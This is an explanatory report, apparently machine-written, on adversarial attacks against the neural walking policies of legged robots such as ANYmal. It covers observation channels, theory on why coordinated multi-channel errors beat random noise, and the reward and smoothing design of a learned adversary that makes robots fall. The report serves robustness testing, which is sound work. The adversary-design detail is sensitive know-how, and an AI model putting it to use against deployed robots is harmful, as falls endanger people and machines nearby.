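# Combined adversarial attacks on the sensor inputs of legged robots, and why noise in one channel misses the worst cases

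## What a legged robot senses, and what it means to attack several channels

Legged robots walk on two or four legs. Their makers intend them for transport, underground inspection and rescue work, often on ground that wheeled robots can't cross. In much current research, a neural network called a policy controls the walking. It takes in sensor readings and outputs positions for the leg joints many times a second.

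An adversarial attack on a policy is a series of small disturbances chosen by a person, or more often a search program, to make the robot fall. A combined attack disturbs more than one thing in the same run, such as the robot's estimate of its tilt and the speed command. The main study of combined attacks on walking robots is *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked with the four-legged robot ANYmal. Their adversary is a testing tool that stands in for sensor noise, outside disturbances and hazardous user commands, which they regard as the main sources of failure. A real intruder is also conceivable. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes how someone could read a robot's stride from a video feed and time a disturbance to the moment when its footing is weakest.

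Sensor errors found by deliberate search may do more harm than random errors of the same size, and errors in several inputs may do more harm than errors in one. These two claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### From sensor to motor

A walking policy repeatedly turns sensor readings into commands for the robot's joints. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) in the trunk senses acceleration and rotation, and an encoder at each joint reads its angle. Some robots also use lidar or depth cameras to measure the ground. A program called the state estimator combines the raw readings to estimate quantities that no single sensor measures cleanly, mainly the trunk's tilt and velocity. These numbers, together with a speed command from a person or a navigation program, form a list called the observation vector. The policy turns this list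 into a target angle for each joint. Other outputs are possible, but *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, finds that most work on four-legged robots uses joint targets.

Motors need torques, so a short formula at each joint, the proportional-derivative or PD controller, converts the target. *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023) gives it in the usual form:

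torque = kₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the movement. *LocoWM* (2026) uses a four-legged Unitree robot with wheels for feet, and sets kₚ = 50 and k_d = 1 for the leg joints. With these values, a target 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) away from a resting joint produces 5 newton-metres of torque, and the limit is 23.5.

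The loop then starts again, typically 50 times a second, which is the rate *HuMBLE* (2026) reports for all of its robots. Motor updates are more frequent. In *LoComposition* (2026), a low-level loop sends the latest target to the robot 500 times a second, so each policy output is used for about ten motor updates.

As their hard case, Shi and colleagues used the policy from *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Team CERBERUS ran it on ANYmal in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in real underground environments, and it rarely fails in the field. It also runs at 50 steps a second. It outputs timing offsets for the gait and corrections to the joint targets, which is slightly unusual. Its terrain map refreshes only 20 times a second, so successive steps sometimes use the same map.

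### The observation vector

Shi and colleagues list everything that this policy receives at each step. The totals below are sums over their list.

| Group of inputs | Contents | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Command | forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate | 3 |
| Body state | gravity vector (3), body velocity (6) | 9 |
| Joints | position (12), velocity (12), previous target (12) | 36 |
| Terrain | heights of the ground around the feet | 208 |
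| History and gait phase | earlier joint positions (36), velocities (24) and targets (12), gait phase (13) | 85 |
| All inputs | | 341 |

The first 48 numbers cover the command and the body. The 208 terrain heights come from sample points in five rings around each of the four feet. The rings have 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16 points, for a total of 52 per foot. A channel is a group of related inputs, such as the orientation, the joint readings, the terrain heights or the speed command.

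The policy receives orientation as the gravity vector, the direction of "down" relative to the robot's trunk. For a level robot, this vector is (0, 0, −1). If the trunk leans sideways by 3 degrees, the sideways component has a magnitude of 0.052 (the sine of 3 degrees) and the vertical component barely changes. An error in the estimated lean therefore changes very few numbers, and only slightly. An error in heading alone does not change a level robot's gravity vector.

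Some channels are more reliable than others. According to Shi and colleagues, joint encoders have negligible errors, whereas IMU noise and mismatches between the estimator's model and the robot cause errors in the estimated body pose. Linear velocity is even less reliable, because calculating it from an IMU alone requires adding up accelerations over time, and small errors accumulate. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) therefore leaves it out of the policy's inputs, while *HuMBLE* keeps it and relies on the state estimate.

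Newer policies still use the same channels, with most of the variation in the terrain input. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion*, trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot with 29 motorised joints. It receives 96 numbers covering angular velocity, gravity vector, velocity command, joint positions, joint velocities and the previous action, plus a terrain map of 33 by 21 cells. Linear velocity is missing here as well. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists 235 inputs for ANYmal and three four-legged Unitree models: 48 numbers of the same kinds as the first 48 in the table, followed by 187 terrain heights.

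Roboticists divide these inputs into proprioception, which senses the robot's own body, and exteroception, which senses its surroundings. They call a policy without terrain inputs "blind", and blind policies can walk over a good deal of uneven ground.

### How a policy learns to walk

Engineers train the policy, a neural network, by reinforcement learning instead of writing its behaviour by hand. A simulated robot tries out movements, and a formula called the reward scores each step, giving more for keeping to the commanded speed and staying up, and less for wasting energy. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *GPO* (2026) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the standard choice for legged robots. Fu and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for two stages of 10,000 rounds each, which took one day on a single processor. Training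 aims to maximise the expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is an average over whatever the simulator produces. A disturbance that occurs once in a million runs hardly changes that average, however bad the fall.

A simulator never matches the real machine, and the usual remedy is domain randomization. The engineer varies the simulated physics from run to run, adds noise to the inputs and pushes the robot, hoping that a policy trained on all these variants will also work in reality. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, give typical values for a humanoid. Friction varies between 0.4 and 1.0, the robot's mass by 2 kg either way and its centre of mass by 5 cm, and a push of up to 0.8 m/s arrives every 3 to 7 seconds. They add noise of up to 0.05 to each component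 of the gravity vector, and *LocoWM* uses the same figure. In a nearly level robot, 0.05 corresponds to a tilt error of about 2.9 degrees, almost exactly the 3 degrees that Shi and colleagues later allowed their adversary. Both training set-ups are for other robots, so we can't draw conclusions from them about the ANYmal policy, but an error of this size is not unusual. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that random variation does not pick out a network's specific weaknesses and that too much of it makes the policy worse.

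*LocoWM* adds noise to its policy's sensor inputs but not to the command. Fu and colleagues draw a new speed command every 10 seconds and hold it constant in between. Such training covers many commands, but few that change from one instant to the next.

### What counts as an attack

Write oₜ for the correct observation vector at step t and π for the policy. Without interference the policy's output is π(oₜ). Under attack on its inputs it is

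aₜ = π(oₜ + dₜ)

where the adversary chooses dₜ within two limits. Each entry of dₜ must stay below a maximum size, |dₜ| ≤ ε, and it may change only so much between steps, |dₜ − dₜ₋₁| ≤ ρ. Entries that the adversary may not touch have ε = 0. The quantities open to change, with their limits, make up the attack space. Shi and colleagues set the limit for orientation on the angles themselves and cap the change per step at a tenth of the maximum, so that a tilt error needs at least ten steps, a fifth of a second, to grow from nothing to full size.

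Testing a policy with unlimited attacks would be pointless. A force of 10,000 newtons knocks over any 50 kg robot, as Shi and colleagues remark, so we learn nothing about the policy from the fall. The rate limit rules out errors that flip from one extreme to the other every fiftieth of a second, which real estimators do not produce. Zhang and colleagues add a different kind of limit by penalizing their adversary for every step at which it interferes, which pushes it towards attacking at a few critical moments.

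Random noise fits the same formula. A random generator draws dₜ from a fixed distribution whatever the robot is doing, while a learned adversary is a second network that computes dₜ from the robot's current state. Both can have the same ε and ρ. The worst case is the sequence of disturbances within the limits that does the most harm, and it may be so rare that no random generator would ever draw it.

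A false sensor reading can change how the robot moves, which in turn changes later readings. Suppose the robot stands level and the adversary alters the gravity vector to show a 3-degree lean to the left. The policy then sets joint targets for a leaning robot, and the trunk may begin to tip. At the next step, the sensors measure the real tilt, and the adversary adds its next error to that measurement.

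### Readings, commands and pushes

The formula best fits a false reading, in which a sensor or estimator reports a state that differs from the body's true state. With a hostile command, the policy has no true value to recover. If the adversary asks for a quick step to the left, the three command numbers are exactly what the robot has been asked to do. The formula can still describe this attack if dₜ is the difference from the command the operator would have given. A bad command also doesn't require a malicious operator. In Yao and colleagues' system, a program that follows written directions sets the target, and a correction module adjusts the speed command whenever the robot strays from its course.

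A push adds no error to the input vector, so when the force acts, every number in oₜ is correct and dₜ is zero. The force changes the body's motion, which the sensors then measure. Shi and colleagues specify that the controller has no measurement of the force itself.

The word "modality" has two meanings in the literature. Miki and colleagues use it in the ordinary sense, for proprioception and exteroception. Shi and colleagues use "multi-modal" for attacks that combine command, observation and outside force, and this report follows their usage from here on.

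| Modality | What the adversary changes | Input channels affected directly |
|---|---|---|
| Command | requested speed and turning rate | one (command) |
| Observation | estimated roll, pitch and yaw | one (orientation) |
| Outside force | pushes on the trunk or the feet | none |

A single-channel attack changes only one modality. A push alone counts as one, although it falsifies no input. In a combined attack, one adversary chooses changes to two or three modalities together and applies them in the same run. Combining a command attack with an orientation error corrupts two channels of the policy's input. Combining either one with force corrupts one channel and pushes the body. None of these combinations falsifies two sensor readings, because the command is not a sensor reading. Shi and colleagues do not attack the joint encoders, which they consider too accurate to be worth attacking. They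 also do not attack the 208 terrain heights, though they name them as a likely weakness. If the orientation error reaches the policy only through the gravity vector, their adversary alters six of the 341 input numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also use the term "joint attacks", but in a different sense. Their adversary changes both the policy's inputs and its outputs, and the output changes imitate slow or worn motors.

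### Two comparisons in one grid

With these terms the two claims about attacks become two directions in a table.

| | One modality | Several modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | | |
| Searched-for errors | | |

A test of the first claim compares random disturbances with ones chosen by an adversary, keeping the modalities and limits the same. A test of the second compares disturbances in one modality with disturbances in several, using the same method to choose them. An experiment that compares random pushes with a learned attack on tilt and command together changes both the method and the modalities. If the robot withstands the pushes but falls under the attack, the result is consistent with either claim and doesn't show which change made the difference.

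Ordinary domain randomization belongs in the upper right cell because it disturbs many inputs and the robot's body in the same run, but it does not coordinate these disturbances. Comparisons along a row are hard to interpret because an adversary that can use the full ranges of both tilt error and commands has more disturbance available than one limited to tilt error. If a robot falls only to the combination, the attack may have been better coordinated or just larger.

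## Theory: why coordinated errors do more harm than random noise or errors in one channel

Simple models can separate these two explanations without a robot simulation. The usual formal setting is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They are a different group from Zhang, Cao and colleagues, who wrote the humanoid study.

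### The adversary faces a learning problem

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, a reward R, a discount γ and the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of the false states that an adversary may report when the true state is s. At each step the adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s) and the policy chooses an action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. For a robot standing level, B(s) might contain all the states that differ from the true one by at most 3 degrees of tilt.

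Suppose the policy has finished learning and stays fixed. Its worst-case value V(s) is the return it collects from state s when the adversary chooses as well as possible:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The false state enters only through the policy π, and the physics depends only on the true state. The term γV(s′) covers everything the adversary can still do later, so the adversary's best false reading now may do no immediate damage but lead to a state where later errors do more harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an initial guess for V converges to the true worst case.

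Nobody can run that calculation exactly for a robot with hundreds of inputs. But the adversary's task is a reinforcement-learning problem, because the robot's fixed policy is part of the adversary's environment. The 2020 paper proves this as a lemma, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses it to build an attack. The attack treats the policy and the physics as one new decision process, whose actions are false states. Its transition rule is Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a). Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, plus a large penalty for any false state outside B(s). The best policy for this new process is the strongest attack on the robot's policy. Such an optimum exists under mild conditions, and a standard algorithm such as PPO can search for it by running the robot's policy, without access to the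 network's weights.

For a legged robot, the adversary's state must include the previous error if there is a rate limit, because the errors allowed now depend on it. The ANYmal policy that Shi and colleagues attacked uses a network with memory, so the state must also include the contents of that memory. The merging works the same way for commands and pushes. Against a fixed policy they are further actions with limits, so the theory also covers combined attacks.

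A learned adversary may still miss the best attack, which is why the 2021 paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks. So although a successful attack proves that the robot has a weakness, failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it has none.

The 2021 paper also shows how little freedom an adversary needs. In its example, an agent crosses a grid towards a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary may misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent uses a table of the best move for every cell instead of a neural network, and it always reaches the target without interference. The trained adversary repeatedly makes it walk into a trap. A policy can therefore be perfect for correct readings and still have no protection against false ones, even when there is no neural network to respond oddly to unusual inputs. A policy computed to remember past observations almost cancelled the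 adversary's effect.

The defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which no memoryless policy is best in every state. They also derive a weak upper limit on the damage. Let D be the most that any allowed false state can change the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is then at most 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × D × the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 19,802. The loss can never exceed 200 times the largest reward, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.01. The factor is so large because a changed action alters the states that follow, and the loss can build up over many steps.

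### Random noise and the worst case

That build-up is also the main reason why errors found by search can do more harm than random ones. Suppose every error pushes the robot towards the same fall with the same strength, each error is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the damage is the sum of all n errors. An adversary sets every error to 1, so the damage is n. If the errors are instead independent and uniformly random between −1 and 1, each has a variance of 1/3, so their sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(n/3). The worst case is therefore √(3n) standard deviations from the mean.

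Hoeffding's bound, an inequality for sums of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that random noise comes close to the worst case. The probability that n errors sum to at least t is at most exp(−t²/(2n)), or exp(−n/8) when t is half the worst case. A policy running at 50 steps per second receives 50 errors per second through one channel, or 150 through three, if each channel supplies one number per step.

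| | 50 errors (one channel, 1 second) | 150 errors (three channels, 1 second) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of random noise | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Distance of the worst case, in standard deviations | 12.2 | 21.2 |
| Bound on the chance of reaching half the worst case | 0.0019 | 0.000000007 |

Hoeffding's bound overestimates the chance. For 50 errors, a normal approximation gives about 5 in ten billion, or one second in roughly 70 years of walking. A large simulation with thousands of robots might produce one such second.

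The figures in the right-hand column depend on the number of independent errors, regardless of which channels they come from. Three seconds of errors in a single channel also make 150 errors and give the same figures, so the column is not evidence that errors in several channels do more harm than errors in one.

The same square root appears in work on image recognition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that for a linear classifier with d inputs, a disturbance in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest disturbance that changes the classifier's answer. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the decision boundary, so a random disturbance moves the input only slightly toward that boundary. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between pairs of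 classes curve little enough, and their measurements on image networks fit it closely. For one of those networks, √d is about 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, gives the same scaling for uniform noise on linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

A walking robot responds to its sensors repeatedly, whereas an image classifier answers once. If Shi and colleagues' adversary alters six input numbers at each step, its advantage over random noise at any one step is only about √6, or 2.4. Over 50 steps it alters 300 numbers, which would raise the advantage to about √300, or 17. On this reasoning, most of the advantage comes from keeping the errors consistent over time.

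The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues tests the prediction on four standard simulated robots, one of which, Ant, has four legs. Random noise and the learned attack could both change the whole observation vector, with the same maximum error. The figures are average rewards over 50 runs.

| Simulated body | No attack | Uniform random noise | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
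| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |

Random noise reduced Ant's reward by about 7 percent, while the learned attack made it move backwards. Ant has by far the most inputs (111, against 11 to 17 for the others) and lost the smallest share of its reward to random noise, as the square-root argument would suggest, though four bodies with different error limits can't establish a trend. The reported result is for the most damaging attack from several training settings, which favours the adversary somewhat, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Since both kinds of error had access to the same inputs, the comparison bears only on the first claim, that coordinated errors do more harm than random noise.

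### Where the noise argument weakens

The calculation applies only when errors are independent from step to step, so it does not cover a constant bias. If a generator draws one random value and holds it for the whole second, the errors never cancel, and their sum reaches half the worst case with a probability of 1 in 4. When three channels each hold their own random value, the probability drops to 7 percent because errors in different channels can partly cancel. Noise that changes every ten steps falls between fully independent noise and a constant bias. It has only five independent draws in 50 steps, which puts the worst case 3.9 standard deviations from the mean instead of 12.2.

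This matters for any fair test because independent noise would break Shi and colleagues' rate limit almost constantly. Random noise that respects the limit has to drift, and drifting noise does more damage than the table suggests. One of their random push tests applies a constant force, and in the equal-strength model, a constant push in the right direction is the worst case.

Real estimation errors also drift, as Shi and colleagues note, so the tiny probabilities in the table don't estimate how often a real robot will encounter a dangerous sequence. They show only that tests with independent noise will almost never produce one.

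The assumption that all errors have equal strength also fails for walking, because a working controller corrects the robot's posture and old errors fade. If each error loses a tenth of its effect at every step, the worst possible sum is 10 however long the attack lasts, which is 7.5 standard deviations from the mean under random noise. The adversary keeps an advantage, but it stops growing after about a second.

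An error that tips the robot while its left feet carry the weight may steady it half a stride later, so the effects of a constant error can cancel out. Suppose the harm is the sum of the errors at each step, weighted by +1 for 25 steps and −1 for the next 25. A constant error then adds up to zero, while an adversary that reverses an error of size 1 when the weight changes reaches a total of 50. If the error can change by at most 0.1 per step, the reversal takes 20 steps and the total drops to 40, provided the error starts at full size. A test with constant errors would find no harm in this example.

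A search adds little if the robot falls easily. If a fall needs only 5 of the possible 50, independent noise will cause one in about 11 percent of seconds. A search is most useful for controllers that have already survived ordinary noise.

Training a policy to survive every conceivable sequence of errors may make it too cautious, which is an argument against using the worst case at all. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, propose a compromise between domain randomization, which they say treats all disturbances equally, and the pure worst case, which they consider overly pessimistic. Their adversary may make bad outcomes more likely, but only within a limit on how far the probabilities move from their original values, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Always picking the worst of m equally likely outcomes requires a divergence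 of log m, or 6.9 for a thousand outcomes. Under a smaller limit, the adversary must leave some probability on the other outcomes. The method addresses errors in the simulated physics, not false sensor readings, but the same measure could rank attacks on sensors by how improbable they are.

### Several channels and one

The argument for the second claim begins with the fact that, for any robot, the best attack on a set of channels does at least as much harm as the best attack on any single channel in the set. For example, an adversary that can change both tilt and command can leave the command alone, so every tilt-only attack is also available to it.

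The argument is guaranteed to hold only if each channel keeps its full range when others are added and the search finds the worst attack. Real searches are imperfect, and adding channels gives them more possibilities to explore, so a learned adversary might find a weaker attack in the larger space than in the smaller one. The argument also doesn't establish how much worse the worst combined attack is than the worst attack on one channel, and the two may be equally harmful.

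Now suppose that a fall needs a total disturbance of 10, that each of three channels can contribute at most 6, and that their effects add up without interacting. No single channel can cause a fall, but any two can reach 12 and all three can reach 18. The same pattern appears whenever each channel can supply at least half of what a fall needs but not all of it. If each could contribute at most 4, only all three together would succeed. Shi and colleagues compared all seven combinations of their three modalities, but finding that every single-channel attack failed and every combined attack succeeded would not by itself show that the channels interact.

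To test whether spreading a disturbance over several channels does more harm in itself, we have to hold its total size constant, and the result depends on how we measure size. One rule is that the fractions of full range used in each channel must sum to 1. Two channels at half range then give 3 + 3 = 6, the same as one channel at full range. If the channels had unequal strengths, putting everything into the strongest would do the most harm. In a linear model, a combination therefore never does more harm under this rule than the strongest channel alone.

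A Euclidean rule instead requires the squares of the fractions to sum to 1. Two channels can then each use 71 percent of their range, which gives 8.5, and three can each use 58 percent, which gives 10.4.

| Limit on the attack | Best single channel | Best pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every channel keeps its full range | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Squares of the fractions sum to 1 | 6 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
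| Fractions sum to 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the robot falls at 10, every combination causes a fall under the first rule, only the combination of all three does under the second, and none does under the third. The Euclidean row matches another result by Fawzi and colleagues, who found that an adversary restricted to a randomly chosen part of the input space, with m of its d dimensions, needs a disturbance about √(d/m) times as long as one that can search the whole space. For a third of the dimensions, that factor is √3, the same as the ratio of 10.4 to 6 in the Euclidean row. Real channels are not randomly chosen parts of the input, so the agreement is only a guide to what a linear model does.

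Neither rule is inherently right, because there is no standard way to equate a degree of tilt with half a metre per second of commanded speed. Kim and Ghosh (2019) met the same difficulty with camera pixels and laser points in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, and remark that setting equal noise levels for different kinds of sensor is not trivial. For safety, full ranges are often the right choice, since a bad tilt estimate doesn't make the operator's commands less extreme. The strict rule is more informative for finding out whether channels reinforce each other. If two half-strength disturbances bring down a robot that withstands each of them at full strength, simple linear addition can't explain the fall. Even then, the channels may not be reinforcing each other, because each may have diminishing returns, so that half its range already does most of the damage.

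### Redundancy

Errors in several channels can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, most clearly when a system compares its sensors. For example, a hypothetical robot, not ANYmal, might estimate its tilt as the median, or middle value, of three sensor readings. If the robot is standing level and an adversary falsifies one sensor, the other two still read zero, so the median stays at zero however large the false reading is. If the adversary makes two sensors read 3 degrees, the median becomes 3 degrees.

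An error in one channel does not move the median here, but equal errors in two channels shift it by their full amount. Readings of +3 and −3 degrees would leave the median at zero. Random noise lacks this coordination, so two independent random errors of up to 3 degrees make the median wrong by more than 1.5 degrees in only one case out of eight. Even under the strict budget, matching errors of half the range in two sensors still shift the median by 1.5 degrees.

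Learned systems seldom contain an explicit median, and Kim and Ghosh show that shared information doesn't automatically protect them. In their model, the correct output is c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃. The first source supplies z₁ and z₃, and the second supplies z₂ and z₃. A linear model can take the shared part z₃ from either source, with weights g₁ and g₂. Any split with g₁ + g₂ = c₃ gives the correct output on clean data, so testing on such data can't distinguish a balanced model from a lopsided one. As an example, with values chosen here for convenience, suppose c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 10, and an attack can change each value from the attacked source by up to 1.

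| Weights on the shared part | Worst error, source 1 attacked | Worst error, source 2 attacked | Worst error, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Balancing the weights lowers the worst single-source error from 10 to 6 but doesn't help against an attack on both sources. Kim and Ghosh's appendix shows more generally that the worst case for a simultaneous attack is the same however the model splits the shared weight, as long as neither source gets a share of the opposite sign. In the balanced row, as in the earlier example, each channel contributes 6 and the two together reach 12, because linear fusion only adds their errors.

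In Kim and Ghosh's neural network experiment, noise in both sources lowered performance by more than the sum of the losses from each alone. They tested a detector that finds cars from camera images and lidar, and added random noise to one source or both. On easy cases, its average precision was 76.4 percent with clean data. Noise in the more vulnerable source reduced it to 47.4, and noise in the other to about 74. Those two losses add up to 31 points, but noise in both sources at once lowered it by 48. The joint loss exceeded the sum by about 7 points on moderate cases and 5 on hard ones. We'd expect this if each clean source partly compensates for the noisy one, although losses in average precision don't have to add. The experiment used random noise, and Kim and Ghosh leave adversarial attacks on deep fusion networks to future work.

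Redundancy between sensors is unlikely to explain the attacks on ANYmal, which falsify only the orientation estimate. A weaker form of this explanation is conceivable, in which the policy normally uses its other inputs to detect errors in the tilt estimate, but an odd command makes the same readings look normal.

### Preparation

In preparation, one channel brings the robot into a posture in which another can topple it, so the order of events matters. Suppose that a robot falls from a disturbance of 10 when its feet are apart, but from only 5 when they are close together. A command to sidestep brings the feet together without disturbing the robot's balance. A tilt error adds a disturbance of 6, which is too small to topple the robot while its feet are apart. The robot falls if the tilt error follows the command while the feet are still close together, but stays up if the tilt error comes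 first.

The adversary uses the command at full range first and the tilt error at full range afterwards, so the attack satisfies even the rule that fractions must sum to 1 at each step. A linear sum can't describe this attack, because the effect of the second error depends on the state that the first one created. The worst-case equation accounts for this through the term γV(s′), which makes a harmless-looking step worthwhile for the adversary if it leads to a worse state for the robot.

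An adversary that looks only one step ahead would miss such attacks. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2021 give some idea of how much weaker such an adversary is. Alongside the learned attack, they ran an older one that changes the policy's current action as much as possible at each step, without accounting for later steps. The older attack left Ant with a reward of 1,759 and HalfCheetah with 1,836, while the learned attack drove both below zero. Foresight isn't the only difference between the two, since the older attack aims to change the action rather than lower the reward.

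Shi and colleagues saw something close to preparation in simulation. On stairs, their adversary first turned ANYmal at the edge of a step and then made it fall. On flat ground it skipped the turn and attacked at once. The adversary could observe the terrain, and the turn helped only where there was an edge to exploit. The example shows planning over time, but it doesn't show that the plan needed two channels. Shi and colleagues do not report which modality caused the turn and which the fall, and a single channel could in principle do both. An experimenter could test this by replaying the recorded attack with one modality removed during the turn, and then with the other removed during the fall.

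## How a combined attack is found by training an adversary

The adversary that turned ANYmal at the edge of a step was a neural network, which Shi and colleagues trained in much the same way as engineers train a robot to walk. They froze the weights of the policy from the underground competition and treated that policy as part of the simulated world. The adversary then learned by trial and error how to make the robot fall.

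### The training loop

At each step the adversary receives the same 341 numbers as the policy. From these it computes three command values; errors in roll, pitch and yaw; and forces on the feet. The policy computes its output from the adversary's command and the false orientation, while the forces act on the simulated legs. A formula then sets the adversary's reward by scoring how close the robot has come to failing.

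The training algorithm is PPO, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely but limits how far each update can change the network.

One network chooses all the disturbances and one reward scores their combined effect, so the adversary can learn sequences such as a sidestep command followed by a tilt error. Runs in which the tilt error comes at the right moment score higher, so training makes that timing more common. Two adversaries trained separately, one on commands and one on tilt, would not be rewarded for finding disturbances that work together.

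The adversary doesn't use the policy's weights, so the same method works on controllers without a neural network. Shi and colleagues tried it on a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the robot's next movements from a model of its physics. They used an open-source controller for the four-legged Unitree A1, and an adversary with the same command and orientation limits made the controller fail in simulation.

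The adversary's 341 inputs don't include the contents of the policy's memory or the previous error, though the theory requires both. The adversary is a plain network with three hidden layers and no memory of its own, so it can only infer both from the few earlier joint readings it receives.

### What the limits allow

The first two columns of figures below follow from the limits Shi and colleagues set for the ANYmal policy, where no value may change by more than a tenth of its maximum per step. The last column is the change per step multiplied by 50 steps per second.

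| Quantity | Largest value, either way | Largest change per step | Largest change per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or sideways speed command | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Turning command | 0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch or yaw | 3° | 0.3° | 15° |
| Force on a foot | 15 N | 1.5 N | 75 N |

Every quantity takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, to go from one extreme to the other. In that time a roll error can swing from −3 to +3 degrees, which moves the sideways component of a level robot's gravity reading from about −0.05 to +0.05. If roll and pitch are both wrong by 3 degrees, the reading shifts by about 0.07.

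None of these disturbances is large. Shi and colleagues give a command that changes at 100 m/s² as an example of an unrealistic one, and the fastest change they allow is one fortieth of that. The foot forces simulate stumbling and slipping, and 15 newtons is about 3 percent of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

The limits come from experience with robots in the field, and each seems reasonable by itself, but there is no penalty for reaching several at once. An adversary can combine the largest tilt error with the fastest change of command and the largest force on every foot, at the moment when the combination is most harmful. The limits restrict only the size of each error and don't account for how often a real robot would meet such a combination.

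### The reward for making a robot fall

During training, the adversary's network changes so as to maximize

E[Σₜ γᵗ(−aliveₜ + extraₜ)] − λ × N₁ × N₂ × … × N_L

The term aliveₜ is 1 at every step until the robot fails. Failure ends the run, so the adversary receives a penalty of 1 per step until then and none afterwards, and it does better the earlier the robot falls. If we take γ = 0.99 as an example, the discounted penalty totals 100 when the robot never falls and about 40 when it falls after one second.

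This penalty gives little guidance at the start of training. As long as no attack topples the robot, all attacks have the same score and PPO can't tell which of them came closest. The extra reward separates them:

extraₜ = c_tilt × g + c_shake × (ωₓ² + ω_y²) + c_torque × Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ| / limitⱼ − 1)

Here g is the vertical component of the gravity vector, which is −1 for an upright robot, 0 for one on its side and +1 for one on its back. The trunk's roll and pitch rates are ωₓ and ω_y. The last term adds up the fractions by which the torque τⱼ at each joint exceeds its motor's limit.

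To cause falls, Shi and colleagues set the three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5. The adversary's reward is then −1.1 per step when the robot stands upright and still. A trunk roll of 2 radians per second adds 0.2, and one motor working 10 percent over its limit adds 0.5. A lean of 30 degrees adds only 0.013, so the tilt term has little effect until the robot is well into a fall.

These weights leave a loophole. An upright robot with one motor 22 percent over its limit gives the adversary a score of zero, the same as a fallen robot. If the motor went further over its limit, the adversary would score higher by keeping the robot upright than by making it fall. The adversary still learned to cause falls with these weights, so the loophole seems not to have mattered here.

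### Turning abrupt errors into smooth ones

The last part of the objective is a penalty that favours smoother output. Without it, the learned attacks jumped between opposite extremes, a pattern control engineers call "bang-bang". A linear model predicts this, because its most harmful error always lies at one limit or the other. Shi and colleagues added the penalty because real estimation errors drift rather than jump.

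The penalty works through the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. N₁ to N_L are the infinity norms of the network's L weight matrices, where a matrix's infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its rows. If no input to a layer changes by more than 0.01, no weighted sum in that layer changes by more than 0.01 times the norm of that layer's matrix. The usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, never enlarges a difference. The product of all the norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

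A network with three hidden layers has four weight matrices. If each has a norm of 3, the bound is 81, and halving every norm lowers it to about 5. The robot's state usually changes little within 0.02 seconds, so an adversary with a small constant produces similar disturbances at consecutive steps.

The limit on change per step would not have this effect by itself, because an adversary could stay within it and still sweep from one extreme to the other and back every 0.8 seconds throughout the run. The Lipschitz penalty discourages such sweeps unless the robot's own movement drives them. Shi and colleagues plot one abrupt attack and one smooth attack, and both make the controller fail in simulation, so smoothing did not make the attack too weak in that case.

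### Why reversing the walking reward fails

A simpler design is to give the adversary the policy's own walking reward with the sign reversed. In theory, this reward produces the strongest attack, and it needs no new weights. Shi and colleagues compared it with their own reward and with versions of their reward that each leave out one part.

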